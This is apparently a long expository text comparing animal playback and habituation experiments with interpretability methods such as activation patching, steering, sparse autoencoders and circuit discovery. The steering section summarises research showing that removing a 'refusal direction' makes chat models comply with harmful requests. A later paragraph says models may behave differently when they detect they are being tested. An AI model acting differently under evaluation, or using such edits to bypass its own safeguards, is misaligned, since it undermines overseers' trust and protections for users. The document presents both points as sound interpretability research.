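Vervets have two calls for encounters with neighbouring groups, a long trilling "wrr" and a "chutter" that they often give when the encounter turns aggressive. Monkeys that had stopped responding to one individual's wrr also responded weakly to that individual's chutter, but monkeys that had stopped responding to an individual's leopard alarm still responded strongly to the same individual's eagle alarm. Cheney and Seyfarth concluded that vervets compare calls by what they stand for.

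This conclusion assumes that wrrs and chutters don't simply sound more alike to vervets than leopard and eagle alarms do, which human ears and spectrograms alone can't settle. Zuberbühler's work on Diana monkeys compares monkey calls with the sounds of the predators themselves, which differ much more than the vervet calls do from each other.

Zuberbühler, Cheney and Seyfarth (1999), in *Conceptual semantics in a non-human primate*, played Diana monkeys two sounds separated by five minutes of silence. Monkeys that had first heard their own species' leopard alarm barely responded to a leopard's growl, which normally sets off many alarm calls. The first sound reduced the response to the second only when both were associated with the same predator, even if the two sounded very different.

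In *Interspecies semantic communication in two forest primates*, Zuberbühler replaced the first sound with alarm calls from Campbell's monkeys, a species that often travels with Diana monkeys.

| Campbell's alarm played first | Predator sound played second | Diana groups | Response to predator sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle | Eagle shrieks | 12 | Weak |
| Leopard | Eagle shrieks | 7 | Strong |
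| Leopard | Leopard growls | 11 | Weak |
| Eagle | Leopard growls | 12 | Strong |

Both differences were statistically significant, though not by much (p < 0.05 for eagles and p < 0.03 for leopards, in one-tailed tests). He had very few recordings of predators, so some groups heard the same leopard. That raises the problem of pseudoreplication, which is treating repeated uses of one stimulus as independent evidence.

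These experiments make it hard to argue that Diana monkeys respond only to acoustic features, but they are weaker evidence that the monkeys think of a leopard. Diana monkeys answer a Campbell's leopard alarm with leopard alarms of their own, and may then be less inclined to repeat them for a few minutes. If so, they would respond weakly to a leopard's growl even if the response was all that the alarm and the growl had in common for them. A better test would use two sounds that evoke the same response but have different causes. If the first sound weakened the response to the second, habituation would be affecting the response rather than the meaning.

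The method is also hard to use in the wild. Fischer and colleagues had to abandon many trials because animals walked away, and in one attempt most Barbary macaques hardly responded by the second or third trial. The monkeys may have noticed that the situation was artificial. The team recommends habituation tests on free-ranging animals only when there is no alternative.

Some researchers had hoped to use such tests to build a dictionary of a species' calls, with each call defined by how similar it is to the others. Seyfarth and Cheney report that this proved impossible, mainly because few calls are as specific as predator alarms. Listeners who hear a baboon grunt near an infant, for example, learn who is calling and that the interaction is friendly, but not much else.

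### Two dolphin whistles

Each bottlenose dolphin has a distinctive *signature whistle* that works somewhat like a name. Laela Sayigh of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution and her colleagues found that about half the whistles of free-swimming dolphins in Sarasota Bay, Florida, are not signature whistles. According to Science Focus' *Scientists have almost cracked the secret language of animals*, they identified 20 other whistle types that several dolphins share. They played two of these underwater and filmed the dolphins with drones.

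Type A whistles made dolphins swim away, and type B whistles made them come closer. Sayigh thinks type A is an alarm and type B is a query, something like "what?". The playbacks suggest that dolphins distinguish the two whistles and give early evidence about their function, but other translations would also fit. Dolphins might avoid type A because it means "keep away from me", and might approach type B because they are curious about who is whistling. To support "alarm", researchers would need to show that dolphins give type A mostly when there is danger. To support "query", they could test whether other dolphins answer type B and whether the caller stops once it gets an answer.

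### Copying an activation into another run

The neural network counterpart of playback is *activation patching*. Researchers save the activation h(s) from a source input s, then run the network on a different input b, replacing h(b) with h(s) during the run. If the output changes to what s would have produced, the activation contains something the later layers use.

Kevin Meng and colleagues used a version of this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to find where the language model GPT-2 XL retrieves facts. They first ran the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved its activations. Next, they added random noise to the input embeddings of "Space Needle", which made the model less likely to predict "Seattle". Finally, they repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring a single activation from the original run.

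Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. With the subject's name still scrambled, restoring one activation at layer 15, at the last piece of the name, let the later layers recover an average of 8.7 of those points.

The experiment is better evidence of where the information is than of what the activation means. The restored activation might contain the Space Needle's city, its height and the fact that it is a tower, and the experiment restores all of it at once. A playback experiment would have the same problem if it used a whole minute of forest recording that happened to include an alarm call. The result can also depend on whether the experimenter adds noise to the name or substitutes a different real one. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching* (2023), Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda found that the two methods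 can identify different parts of a model as important. They recommended substitution, because noise can put the model in a state that ordinary text would not produce.

### Adding a direction to steer the output

To test a label for one feature, researchers can add only that feature's direction v to the activation:

h′ = h + αv

This is called *steering*, and α sets its strength, much like the volume of a loudspeaker.

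For example, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues averaged a model's activations on harmful instructions and subtracted the average on harmless ones to get v. Adding v to the activations made the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it made the model comply with harmful ones. This worked in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.

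As with the vervets' calls, the direction could mean either "this request is harmful" or "refuse". In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Jiachen Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a second direction that tracks harmfulness and tested both in a setting where judging a request harmful and refusing it lead to different answers. Steering along the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless requests as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the model's judgement of the request. Researchers could separate a description from an instruction here by changing which response was appropriate, as the vervets' position did in a less controlled way.

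### How often does steering match the label?

One famous success is weak evidence of how well steering works for the average feature. *AxBench* (2025), by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, measures steering on hundreds of concepts in two sizes of the open model Gemma 2. The concepts come from existing labels of sparse autoencoder features. A separate language model gives each steered answer three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that gets zero on any of them gets zero overall. For example, if the user asks for a recipe, an answer that mentions bridges throughout but gives no recipe scores zero.

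Asking the model to include the concept scored about 0.9 on average, while steering with sparse autoencoder features scored below 0.2. Directions trained for each concept scored in between.

These scores measure how useful steering is, so a feature can have some of its labelled effect and still score low. Bad labels could also explain the low average. Most labels describe the text that activates a feature, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that these descriptions often fail to predict how the feature affects the output.

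In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov (2025) scored features separately on how well they capture patterns in the input and on how well they affect the output in an understandable way. Few features scored highly on both. Discarding features with weak output effects made steering two to three times better and roughly competitive with methods that use labelled training data.

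Averages also hide failures on individual inputs. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan et al., 2024) found that the same direction can have the intended effect on some prompts and the opposite effect on others. For some behaviours, the effect was reversed on close to half of the prompts. A biologist who averaged the responses of monkeys in trees, on the ground and in bushes could miss a similar pattern. Knowing which prompts reverse the effect might show what the direction represents.

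### Signals that never occur naturally

Steering can also produce a strong, recognisable effect by driving a feature far beyond its natural range. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic fixed a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its highest observed value, and the model described itself as the bridge. This supports a connection between the feature and the bridge, but no ordinary text makes the feature that active. If a monkey fled from an eagle alarm call played at ten times its natural volume, we would still want to know how it responded at the normal volume.

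Patching a single direction can mislead even when its strength stays within the natural range, as Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023). A simplified example has three neurons. A and C are −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one, while B is always 0. The later layers don't use A. They compute 2B + C and produce a plural verb if the result is positive.

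Now suppose a researcher proposes that the sum A + B represents number. The sum is −1 for singular sentences and 1 for plural ones, so a probe would support the idea. To patch that direction, the researcher raises the sum from −1 to 1 in a singular sentence, which raises A and B by 1 each because the direction weights them equally.

| Activation | A | B | C | 2B + C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular sentence | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
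| Plural sentence | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Singular sentence after patching A + B | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The output switches to plural, as predicted. But the patch worked by changing B, which never changes on real sentences, whereas the output normally depends on C. Makelov and colleagues found this kind of illusion in GPT-2 Small, on a task where the model completes a sentence with the right person's name, and also in experiments on factual recall.

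Zhengxuan Wu and several colleagues argued in a 2024 reply that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because it also covers explanations that most researchers would accept. They attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. Their reply is a good reason not to reject every direction that can be split into an unused part and a normally inactive one. But the example in the table is still an illusion, because we know what the network does and the patch leads to the wrong explanation.

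In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Satchel Grant and colleagues (2025) found that common interventions often move activations away from those a network produces naturally. They distinguished harmless departures, which don't affect later layers, from those that switch on normally inactive pathways. They also trained interventions to stay closer to natural activations. This removes some unnatural states, but an activation can look typical overall and still contain an unusual combination of values.

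Before trusting a patch, researchers can therefore check whether the changed activation resembles any that real inputs produce, and whether the effect survives when they patch only the parts that vary on real inputs. In the example, patching A alone does nothing, which shows that the proposed direction is wrong.

### A habituation test for features

Steering can show that two features have the same effect on the output, but they may produce it for different reasons. A habituation test could help distinguish them. An ordinary language model doesn't get used to a signal as a monkey does, because its weights don't change while it runs, but researchers can imitate habituation with a little extra training.

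Grusha Prasad, Marten van Schijndel and Tal Linzen did something similar with sentences in *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations in Neural Language Models* (2019). They briefly trained language models on sentences with one grammatical structure, then measured how much this raised the probability the models assigned to sentences with other structures. If training on one structure helped with another, they inferred that the models represented the two similarly.

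The following version for features is a proposal. Suppose one feature is active on harmful requests in English and another on harmful requests in French, and adding either to a model's activations on a harmless prompt makes the model refuse. Researchers would train a copy of the model, changing only the layers after the features, until adding the English feature no longer caused refusals. They would then add the French feature. If that no longer caused refusals either, it would suggest that the later layers treat the two features alike.

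The test would need two controls. The first is a feature whose direction is close to the English one but whose label is unrelated, like "lechery" beside "treachery". If this feature loses its usual effect, the training has affected everything nearby. The second is a feature that causes refusals for another reason, such as the model lacking the information it needs. If that feature stops working too, the training has suppressed refusal in general, and the result is not evidence about harmfulness. The Diana monkey experiments lacked this second control.

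Researchers could start every trial from a fresh copy of the model to avoid the fatigue and suspicion that spoil habituation tests in the field. But the extra training might merge two features that the original model kept apart. To see how much the result depends on the procedure, researchers could repeat the test with different amounts of training and train some copies on the French feature first.

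## Design faults that make a decoding look confirmed

In *Design of Song Playback Experiments* (1986), the ornithologist Donald Kroodsma described an imaginary experiment that seems to confirm its hypothesis but has six faults. He pieced it together from designs other researchers had recently published.

The imaginary experiment concerns the blue-winged warbler, a North American songbird. Each male has two songs, one that is much the same everywhere and one that varies from place to place. The researcher wants to know whether males notice these dialects. He records one example of each song in Amherst, Massachusetts, and one of each in Millbrook, New York. He then puts two loudspeakers 20 metres apart, plays the Amherst and Millbrook versions of a song alternately to ten Amherst males, and calls out each bird's position to an assistant.

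A researcher starts in early May with the warbler song that varies, and stops after 20 trials, when the difference in response becomes statistically significant (p = 0.05). Then he runs 20 trials with the other song on the same males and finds no difference (p = 0.50). He concludes that warblers recognise dialects in one song but not in the other.

His results don't justify that conclusion. The Millbrook recording might have more background noise, or the Amherst song might be unusually long. One of the ten males hears his own song, and several hear a neighbour's. Running more trials would not help, because every trial uses the same recordings. Counting those trials as independent evidence is pseudoreplication.

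In 1989 Kroodsma showed that many published studies had used a single recording to represent a whole class of songs. William Searcy and Clive Catchpole discussed this as a problem of external validity, meaning how far a result extends beyond the recordings in the experiment. An experiment with one recording from each of two dialects can show that males respond differently to those recordings, but not that they respond differently to the dialects. *Playback and Studies of Animal Communication*, a 1992 volume edited by Peter McGregor, opened with a consensus statement on design, which included the point that researchers need several examples of each class because songs vary within a class as well as between classes.

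Kroodsma would ideally make a new tape for every trial, and he suggests a minimum of four or five for 20 trials. Synthetic songs remove some accidental differences, but one synthetic song is still only one example. In *Pseudoreplication in playback experiments, revisited a decade later*, Kroodsma, Byers and colleagues (2001) surveyed more recent studies and thought the debate had improved designs. Researchers still reuse recordings when they have few, as Zuberbühler did with leopard recordings.

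### How much a reused recording is worth

Suppose every response has variance σ², two responses to the same recording have correlation r, and responses to different recordings are independent. Averaging m responses to one recording gives a mean with variance

σ² × (1 + (m − 1)r) / m

If r were zero, this would be the usual σ²/m. A positive r makes it larger, because averaging cannot remove whatever the responses share. With N trials in total there are N/m recordings, and averaging over all of them gives a variance of σ² × (1 + (m − 1)r) / N. A sample of n independent trials would have variance σ²/n, so the N trials are worth

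effective sample = N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

For example, 200 trials from 5 recordings give 40 trials per recording (m = 40). If r is 0.5, the effective sample is 200/20.5, or about 10. Spreading the same 200 trials over more recordings would make the effective sample much larger.

| Recordings | Trials with each | Effective sample if r = 0.1 | Effective sample if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 41 | 10 |
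| 20 | 10 | 105 | 36 |
| 40 | 5 | 143 | 67 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 |

With 5 recordings and r = 0.5, even a million trials carry no more information than 10 independent ones. Researchers rarely know r, and five recordings give a poor estimate of it. A safer analysis averages the trials for each recording and treats the five averages as the data.

Testing an animal more than once creates the same problem. Kroodsma counts 20 trials on 10 warblers as a sample of 10, which is what the formula gives when each bird's two responses are perfectly correlated.

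### Prompt templates as recordings

Researchers often test language models on prompts generated from templates, such as "When [A] and [B] went to the shop, [A] gave a drink to". Filling each of five templates with 40 different pairs of names gives 200 prompts, but the 40 prompts from one template share almost all their words.

Suppose amplifying a feature raises the model's score for the correct name by an average of 0.2, with a standard deviation of 1. If the 200 prompts were independent, the standard error would be 1/√200, or 0.07, and the effect would be almost three standard errors above zero. With r = 0.5, the standard error is about 0.32, and the effect is well within the range of chance.

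The size of r depends on the model and the task, but there is evidence that templates can matter a great deal. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) looked for the *circuit* that makes GPT-2 small choose a singular or plural verb, searching separately for each of 1,000 prompts. A circuit is the set of parts of a network, and the connections between them, that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but had almost no connections in common across groups.

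In one experiment, researchers took a circuit that encouraged plural verbs on one prompt and patched it on another, where the model then favoured singular verbs. They argue that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, since people can phrase the task in endlessly many ways. A more modest response is to limit the claim to the templates tested, as a biologist with two recordings can limit conclusions to those recordings.

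### Clever Hans and blind scoring

The imaginary warbler researcher thought of the hypothesis, made the tapes and judged where the birds were, so his hopes could have influenced the data. Kroodsma recommends having an assistant who doesn't know the hypothesis call out the birds' positions. For the song that varies little, the versions from the two places sound the same to human ears, so the researcher could call out the positions himself if nobody told him which version was playing.

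An observer can also influence the subject. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually failed if the questioner did not know the answer or stood out of sight. Questioners unknowingly made tiny movements when the taps reached the right number, and Hans stopped tapping in response.

In interpretability, a person's expectations can affect how they label a feature after reading its top passages, or whether they judge steered text to be "about bridges". Using a language model as the judge does not remove the problem if its instructions name the expected concept. In a blind version, researchers would mix texts steered with the feature, texts steered with other features and unsteered texts. The judge would choose each text's main concept from a list without knowing which condition the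 text came from.

The closest counterpart to Clever Hans is a decoder that gets its answer from something other than the activation. Suppose researchers train a language model to describe a network's activations in words, and also show it the passage the network was processing. The model could write a convincing description from the passage alone. To test this, the researchers could pair the passage with an activation from a different passage. If the description still fits the passage shown, the model is not using the activation.

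### Controls, repetition and missing results

A control stimulus should differ from the test stimulus only in the property researchers want to study. If they compare an eagle alarm with silence, any loud noise might produce the expected difference. In the warbler experiment, the local and foreign songs differ in familiarity as well as dialect, so Kroodsma advises using songs from local males who are not neighbours of the birds being tested. He would also repeat the experiment in Millbrook. If the birds there also respond more strongly to the Amherst recording, that recording is more potent.

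In steering experiments, an unsteered run is the equivalent of a silent playback. Adding a random direction of the same length is a better control, but it may still be too weak, because the network may barely respond to most random directions. A stricter control is to steer with a feature that is active on similar text but has a different label. Researchers can also adapt the Millbrook test by patching in both directions. If copying an activation from a singular sentence into a plural one makes the verb singular, copying in the opposite direction should make it plural. If both patches make the verb singular, something other than number is probably responsible.

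A control with the right content can still differ from the test items in other ways. If harmful prompts come from one dataset and harmless ones from another, a direction that separates them might reflect their length or style rather than harmfulness. Matched pairs such as "how to poison a dog" and "how to feed a dog" would reduce that risk.

Animals may also get used to the loudspeaker. The imaginary researcher finishes all the trials with one song before starting the other, so the males might have lost interest by the time they heard the second. Their motivation could also have changed as the breeding season went on. To avoid both problems, Kroodsma suggests testing both songs during the same period and playing each song first to half of the males.

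When researchers run several trials in one conversation, earlier trials can affect later answers because they remain part of the input, even though a network doesn't tire as birds do. Each trial should therefore start in a new conversation. Models may also distinguish tests from ordinary use and may behave differently in the two, which matters only when a decoding is checked against the model's behaviour.

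The last of the six faults is collecting data until the result is significant. Someone who checks the data after each of five equal batches and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 has about a 14 per cent chance of a false positive, instead of 5 per cent. Kroodsma advises choosing the sample size at the start, or early on by a valid statistical method.

Unpublished null results have a similar effect on a whole field, because people read the studies that happened to find something. Differences in method also make the published results harder to combine. Parker, Greig and colleagues (2018), in *Subspecies status and methods explain strength of response to local versus foreign*, pooled experiments like the warbler one and found that the methods used partly explained how strongly birds responded.

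In interpretability, one person can produce many null results in an afternoon by trying different combinations of layer, feature and steering strength. If there is no real effect, 20 independent tests at the 5 per cent level have a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive. Researchers can guard against this by reporting how many combinations they tried and testing the best one on new prompts.

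### Probes on networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 a group of neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed related to the task. The analysis had tested a huge number of spots without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem and worse ones. Its first example uses 300 sentences from film reviews and a BERT model with random weights. Some components of the activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted the review's sentiment better than chance, even though the network had never been trained.

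Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations, but the probe's success is harder to dismiss. A network with random weights still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn that the activations for "excellent" go with positive reviews. The probe uses information that is in the activations but did not come from training.

The proposed remedy is to train the same kind of probe on B copies of the network with random weights and compute

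p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, if the trained network beats them all, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The test can therefore be cheap.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares probes of trained networks with probes of random copies, using 100 copies for each of three tasks. For sentiment, the probes of the trained BERT beat random guessing at every layer, but their advantage over the random copies was not statistically significant at any layer. For parts of speech, only the probes of BERT's middle layers were significantly better than those of the random copies.

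The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the small language model Pythia-160m. The random copies kept the trained word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words before the first layer. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location, and a probe after the last random layer explained about 38 per cent. The trained layers did better than the random ones, so they added something, but much of the supposed map was already in the embeddings.

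Each baseline keeps some things the same and removes others, so beating it supports a different claim.

| Baseline | What it keeps | What a better real score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The trained network and its inputs | The activations are related to the labels |
| Random weights throughout | The architecture, inputs and labels | Training made the property easier to read |
| Trained embeddings, random later layers | What the network stores about individual words | The later layers added something |

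In an invented example, a sentiment probe scores 50 per cent on shuffled labels, 78 per cent on random networks and 82 per cent on the trained network. Training contributed only 4 points, but the 32-point gap between the trained network and shuffled labels makes it seem that the network learned a lot about sentiment.

A trained network that fails to beat the random ones may still represent the property. The sentiment probes did increasingly well compared with the random copies in later layers. Individual words such as "excellent" or "awful" reveal the sentiment of many reviews, so a fairer test would use sentences whose sentiment depends on how the words combine, as in "not nearly as awful as I expected". None of these baselines shows whether the network uses the property.

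### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of check on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of those models. In the most thorough version, they replaced all of a model's weights with random numbers that matched the mean and variance of each original set of weights.

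They then had a language model label 100 features from each autoencoder. They scored each label by showing the model passages with some words marked and having it judge, from the label, whether the marked words were the ones on which the feature was active.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model new random numbers in place of each word's embedding every time the word appeared, so that a feature had nothing consistent to detect. The control scored little better than chance, so the test can produce low scores.

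The labels on the random networks' features may well have been correct. Many of those features were active on only one word or a few, which makes them easy to label, and a random network preserves enough about its input words for an autoencoder to find such features. Only in the trained networks did features in later layers tend to respond to a wider range of words. The score measures whether a label predicts when a feature is active. It is not a good measure of whether the network has learned anything interesting, although people have used it as evidence of that.

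Similarly, in the LessWrong discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, one participant reports that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other researchers who work on these methods accepted the results as valid but attributed them partly to the automated labelling process. The participant was not surprised that sparse autoencoders pick up features of the data rather than of the model.

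Trained and random networks do differ clearly in some settings. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which label scores distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers, and the gap was larger in their own smallest models than in their big ones. In work on chess, autoencoders recovered far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score is not enough to show that autoencoders have learned something about a trained network.

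Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the network and randomised the decoder instead. They trained autoencoders on the open model Gemma 2 2B while holding part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values. In one version the feature directions stayed fixed, and in another they could move a little. In a third, they held the part that determines which inputs activate each feature random.

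| Measure | Fully trained autoencoders | Partly random autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well labels fit the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts in the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results are more worrying than those on random networks because they include a test of interventions. If features with largely random directions are just as useful for editing facts, success at editing is not good evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

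In one version of the partly random autoencoders, the directions could move a little, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A direction can meet this requirement and still have a similarity of 0.6 with another direction perpendicular to its starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. An autoencoder could therefore learn a good deal about a real feature while staying close to where it started. The version with completely fixed directions is a cleaner baseline, though even there the rest of the autoencoder learns from the network's activations.

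### Circuits that change with the sample

If a circuit is a real part of a network's mechanism, researchers should find roughly the same one when they repeat the search on similar data. They usually measure the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 20 connections each, with 10 in common, have an index of 10/30, or about 0.33.

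*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) tests edge attribution patching, a popular family of methods. Patching every connection separately takes too long in most models, so these methods estimate the effects from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. The tests used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three standard tasks, including choosing singular or plural verbs.

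For each task, 100 new datasets were made by drawing prompts at random, with replacement, from the original. The circuits found using these datasets had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, which for circuits of equal size means sharing about 72 per cent of their connections. On average, a circuit's answer differed from the full model's on 44 per cent of inputs.

That index may exaggerate the problem. When the team generated new datasets or paraphrased the prompts, the average index was about 0.79. Resampling with repeats leaves fewer distinct prompts in each dataset, which probably makes the circuits less stable than they would be with new data. The high index for paraphrases seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' finding that circuits differ between templates, possibly because Méloux and colleagues averaged over whole datasets, which can hide differences between individual prompts.

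The choice of method also affected which circuit was found. In one Llama model, on a task of completing a date with a later year, seven versions of the method produced circuits of between 10 and 33 connections. One of these circuits had an index of only 0.09 with the most typical circuit. In GPT-2 small, changing the amount of noise added to the input also changed which connections seemed important. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets. They acknowledge that their index weights all connections equally, so it could miss a stable core among minor connections that vary.

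Some of the instability comes from the estimates rather than the network. Wu and colleagues developed a more accurate way of scoring connections, and found that it made circuits from different samples at least as similar as the older method did, and often more so. They also traced some alarming scores for individual prompts to the way researchers calculate them. One common measure is

unfaithfulness = |1 − (effect in the circuit) / (effect in the full model)|

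where the effect is how much the output changes when, say, a singular subject replaces a plural one. Suppose this effect is 0.01 in the full model and 0.05 in the circuit. The unfaithfulness is 4, which looks terrible, although the two effects differ by only 0.04. If the effects are 0.80 and 0.60, the unfaithfulness is 0.25, even though the difference is five times as large.

Other researchers have tried to make the search more stable. *CIRCUS* (2026) describes a method that runs the search with many different settings and keeps only the connections that recur. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports that circuits in an image model became more consistent as the number of images increased. In *Certified Circuits* (2026), a procedure that repeatedly leaves out random parts of the data produced nearly identical circuits in 40 runs with different random seeds, with an average overlap of 0.97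 across 100 classes of images.

This is a good answer to the complaint that a circuit depends on the random seed, but it does not show that the circuit is correct or that a different set of images would lead to the same one. A warbler researcher who played the same two recordings in 40 experiments might also get consistent results.

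## Testing which differences matter to the receiver

A decoder can consistently sort signals by differences that don't matter to the receiver. Researchers sort calls by what they can measure, such as pitch, length and the events around them, but animals may ignore some of those differences and respond to others that nobody measured. *Divergent processing strategies for auditory sequence recognition in humans and zebra finches* reports that the two species relied differently on pitch and formants (the resonances that distinguish one vowel from another) when both had to tell short tone sequences apart.

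The habituation test can show whether an animal treats two calls as alike, but a species with 11 call types has 55 pairs to compare. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found a way to test a whole repertoire with one task.

### Asking zebra finches to sort their own calls

Julie Elie sorted the vocalizations of zebra finches, small songbirds from Australia, into 11 call types, using both the sound of each one and the behaviour that went with it. For example, finches exchange a soft "tet" when they are close together, give a loud distance call when they can't see each other, and use a "thuk" as an alarm call.

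Elie, Frédéric Theunissen and colleagues reported in *Science* in September 2025 that finches sort the calls in much the same way. They tested 12 birds (Beckwith, *Zebra finches categorize their vocal calls by meaning*). Each day, the team chose one call type to reward. The birds heard recordings of about six seconds, each of a single call type. If a bird waited until the end of a recording of the rewarded type, it got seeds. Waiting through any other type earned nothing, so the bird did better to peck a button and skip to the next recording.

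The recordings came from a library of about 8,000 calls by more than 30 birds. A finch rarely heard the same recording twice, so it could not succeed by memorising them. *Zebra finches reveal a new level of vocal intelligence* (2025) reports that, over 73,329 trials, the birds identified every call type better than chance. They also applied what they had learned to new callers. When the team reversed the rule for new callers, the birds at first kept following the old rule and adapted slowly. They were therefore probably not relying on individual voices, unlike the classifier in the invented example of eagle and food calls.

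As Salis and colleagues point out, the task also works for calls like "stay put", which are hard to test with ordinary playback.

### Why the mistakes are informative

The birds' success shows they can hear the differences between call types, but not that those differences normally matter to them. Someone paid to distinguish the words "sofa" and "couch" would do it easily, even though the difference hardly matters in conversation.

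Mistakes are better evidence of which calls finches treat as alike. Finches that sorted calls only by sound would mostly confuse the ones that sound most similar, as a person might mishear "sofa" as "soda". If they also grouped calls by use, they would sometimes confuse calls that sound quite different but have similar uses, like "sofa" and "couch".

| Pair of calls | How they sound | How finches use them | Did finches confuse them? |
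|---|---|---|---|
| Tet and distance call | Very different | Both for keeping in contact | Sometimes |
| Tet and thuk | Similar | Contact and alarm | Seldom |
| Aggressive call and distress call | Similar | Both during attacks | Sometimes |

The first two pairs are the useful ones because sound and use predict opposite results. Sanders reports that finches seldom confused tets with thuks, while Tel Aviv University's *Do Zebra Finches Understand Meaning?* (2026) says they never did. Either way, similar sound was not enough to cause many mistakes.

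Scientific American's *A scientist deciphered zebra finches’ vocabulary* gives aggression and distress calls as an example of confusion by meaning. But it also mentions that Elie's algorithm, which used only sound, had trouble telling the two apart. Similar meaning and similar sound would both predict this confusion, so it cannot help us choose between the two explanations.

The team also used a classifier to map the calls by acoustic similarity, then compared this map with the birds' whole pattern of mistakes. Calls with similar uses lay closer together on a map based on the birds' choices than on the acoustic map. Salis and colleagues report that similarity of meaning explained the errors better than acoustic distance did.

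### Do finches understand the calls?

Elie said in Free Press Journal's *Breaking The Bird Barrier* that the responses indicate "a mental imagery of the meaning" of the calls. Theunissen said the team had shown "indirectly" that birds understand what they are saying. There are simpler explanations for the same mistakes.

One explanation is that the acoustic map does not match what a finch hears. Tets and distance calls both have a very clear pitch. If finches give more weight to clear pitch than the classifier did, the two calls may sound fairly similar to them. Researchers could test this by training another songbird species with similar hearing on the same recordings. These birds would never have learned how zebra finches use the calls, so they could judge them only by sound. If they also confused tets with distance calls, acoustic similarity would be the better explanation.

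Another possibility is that finches associate the two contact calls because they hear them from the same companions in similar situations. Finches do learn from such experience. In *Social familiarity strengthens neural and vocal responses to conspecific calls*, males that had shared a cage with a female for at least five days answered her calls more often and faster than those of unfamiliar birds. This does not show that association caused the mistakes in Elie's task. A direct test would play finches two artificial sounds close together for several weeks, without giving the sounds a common use, and then check whether the birds confuse them.

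The calls might also evoke similar feelings. A finch might wait calmly through both contact calls but cut off a thuk because alarm calls are unpleasant. *Conspecific alarm calls, but not food-associated calls* describes a way to test separately whether calls evoke feelings or objects, using Kanzi, a bonobo who had learned to communicate with printed symbols. After each of 96 bonobo calls, he had to pick the matching symbol from three. The correct symbol could represent an emotion or an object. Kanzi matched alarm calls to both kinds of symbol, but did not do so with food calls. This is a good test, though few animals have the training it requires.

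Which of these explanations is right matters for checking a dictionary of calls. If the acoustic map is wrong, the mistakes are not evidence that finches group calls by use. If finches learned to associate calls with each other or with feelings, Elie's groups would still correspond to something the birds learned about the calls, even if the birds have no mental image of what a call means.

### What neurons in the finch brain distinguish

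Ten years before the *Science* study, Elie and Theunissen (2015), in *Meaning in the avian auditory cortex*, looked for call types in the activity of single neurons. They played nine types of call to six anaesthetised finches and recorded 914 neurons. For each neuron, a decoder compared the neuron's response to a call with its typical responses to all the recordings, and predicted which recording the bird had heard. A *confusion matrix* tabulates these predictions against the recordings that were actually played.

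For 404 of the neurons, the confusion matrix contained more information about call type than nearly all of 1,000 versions with shuffled labels. On average, each of these neurons provided only about 9 per cent of the information needed to identify the call type perfectly.

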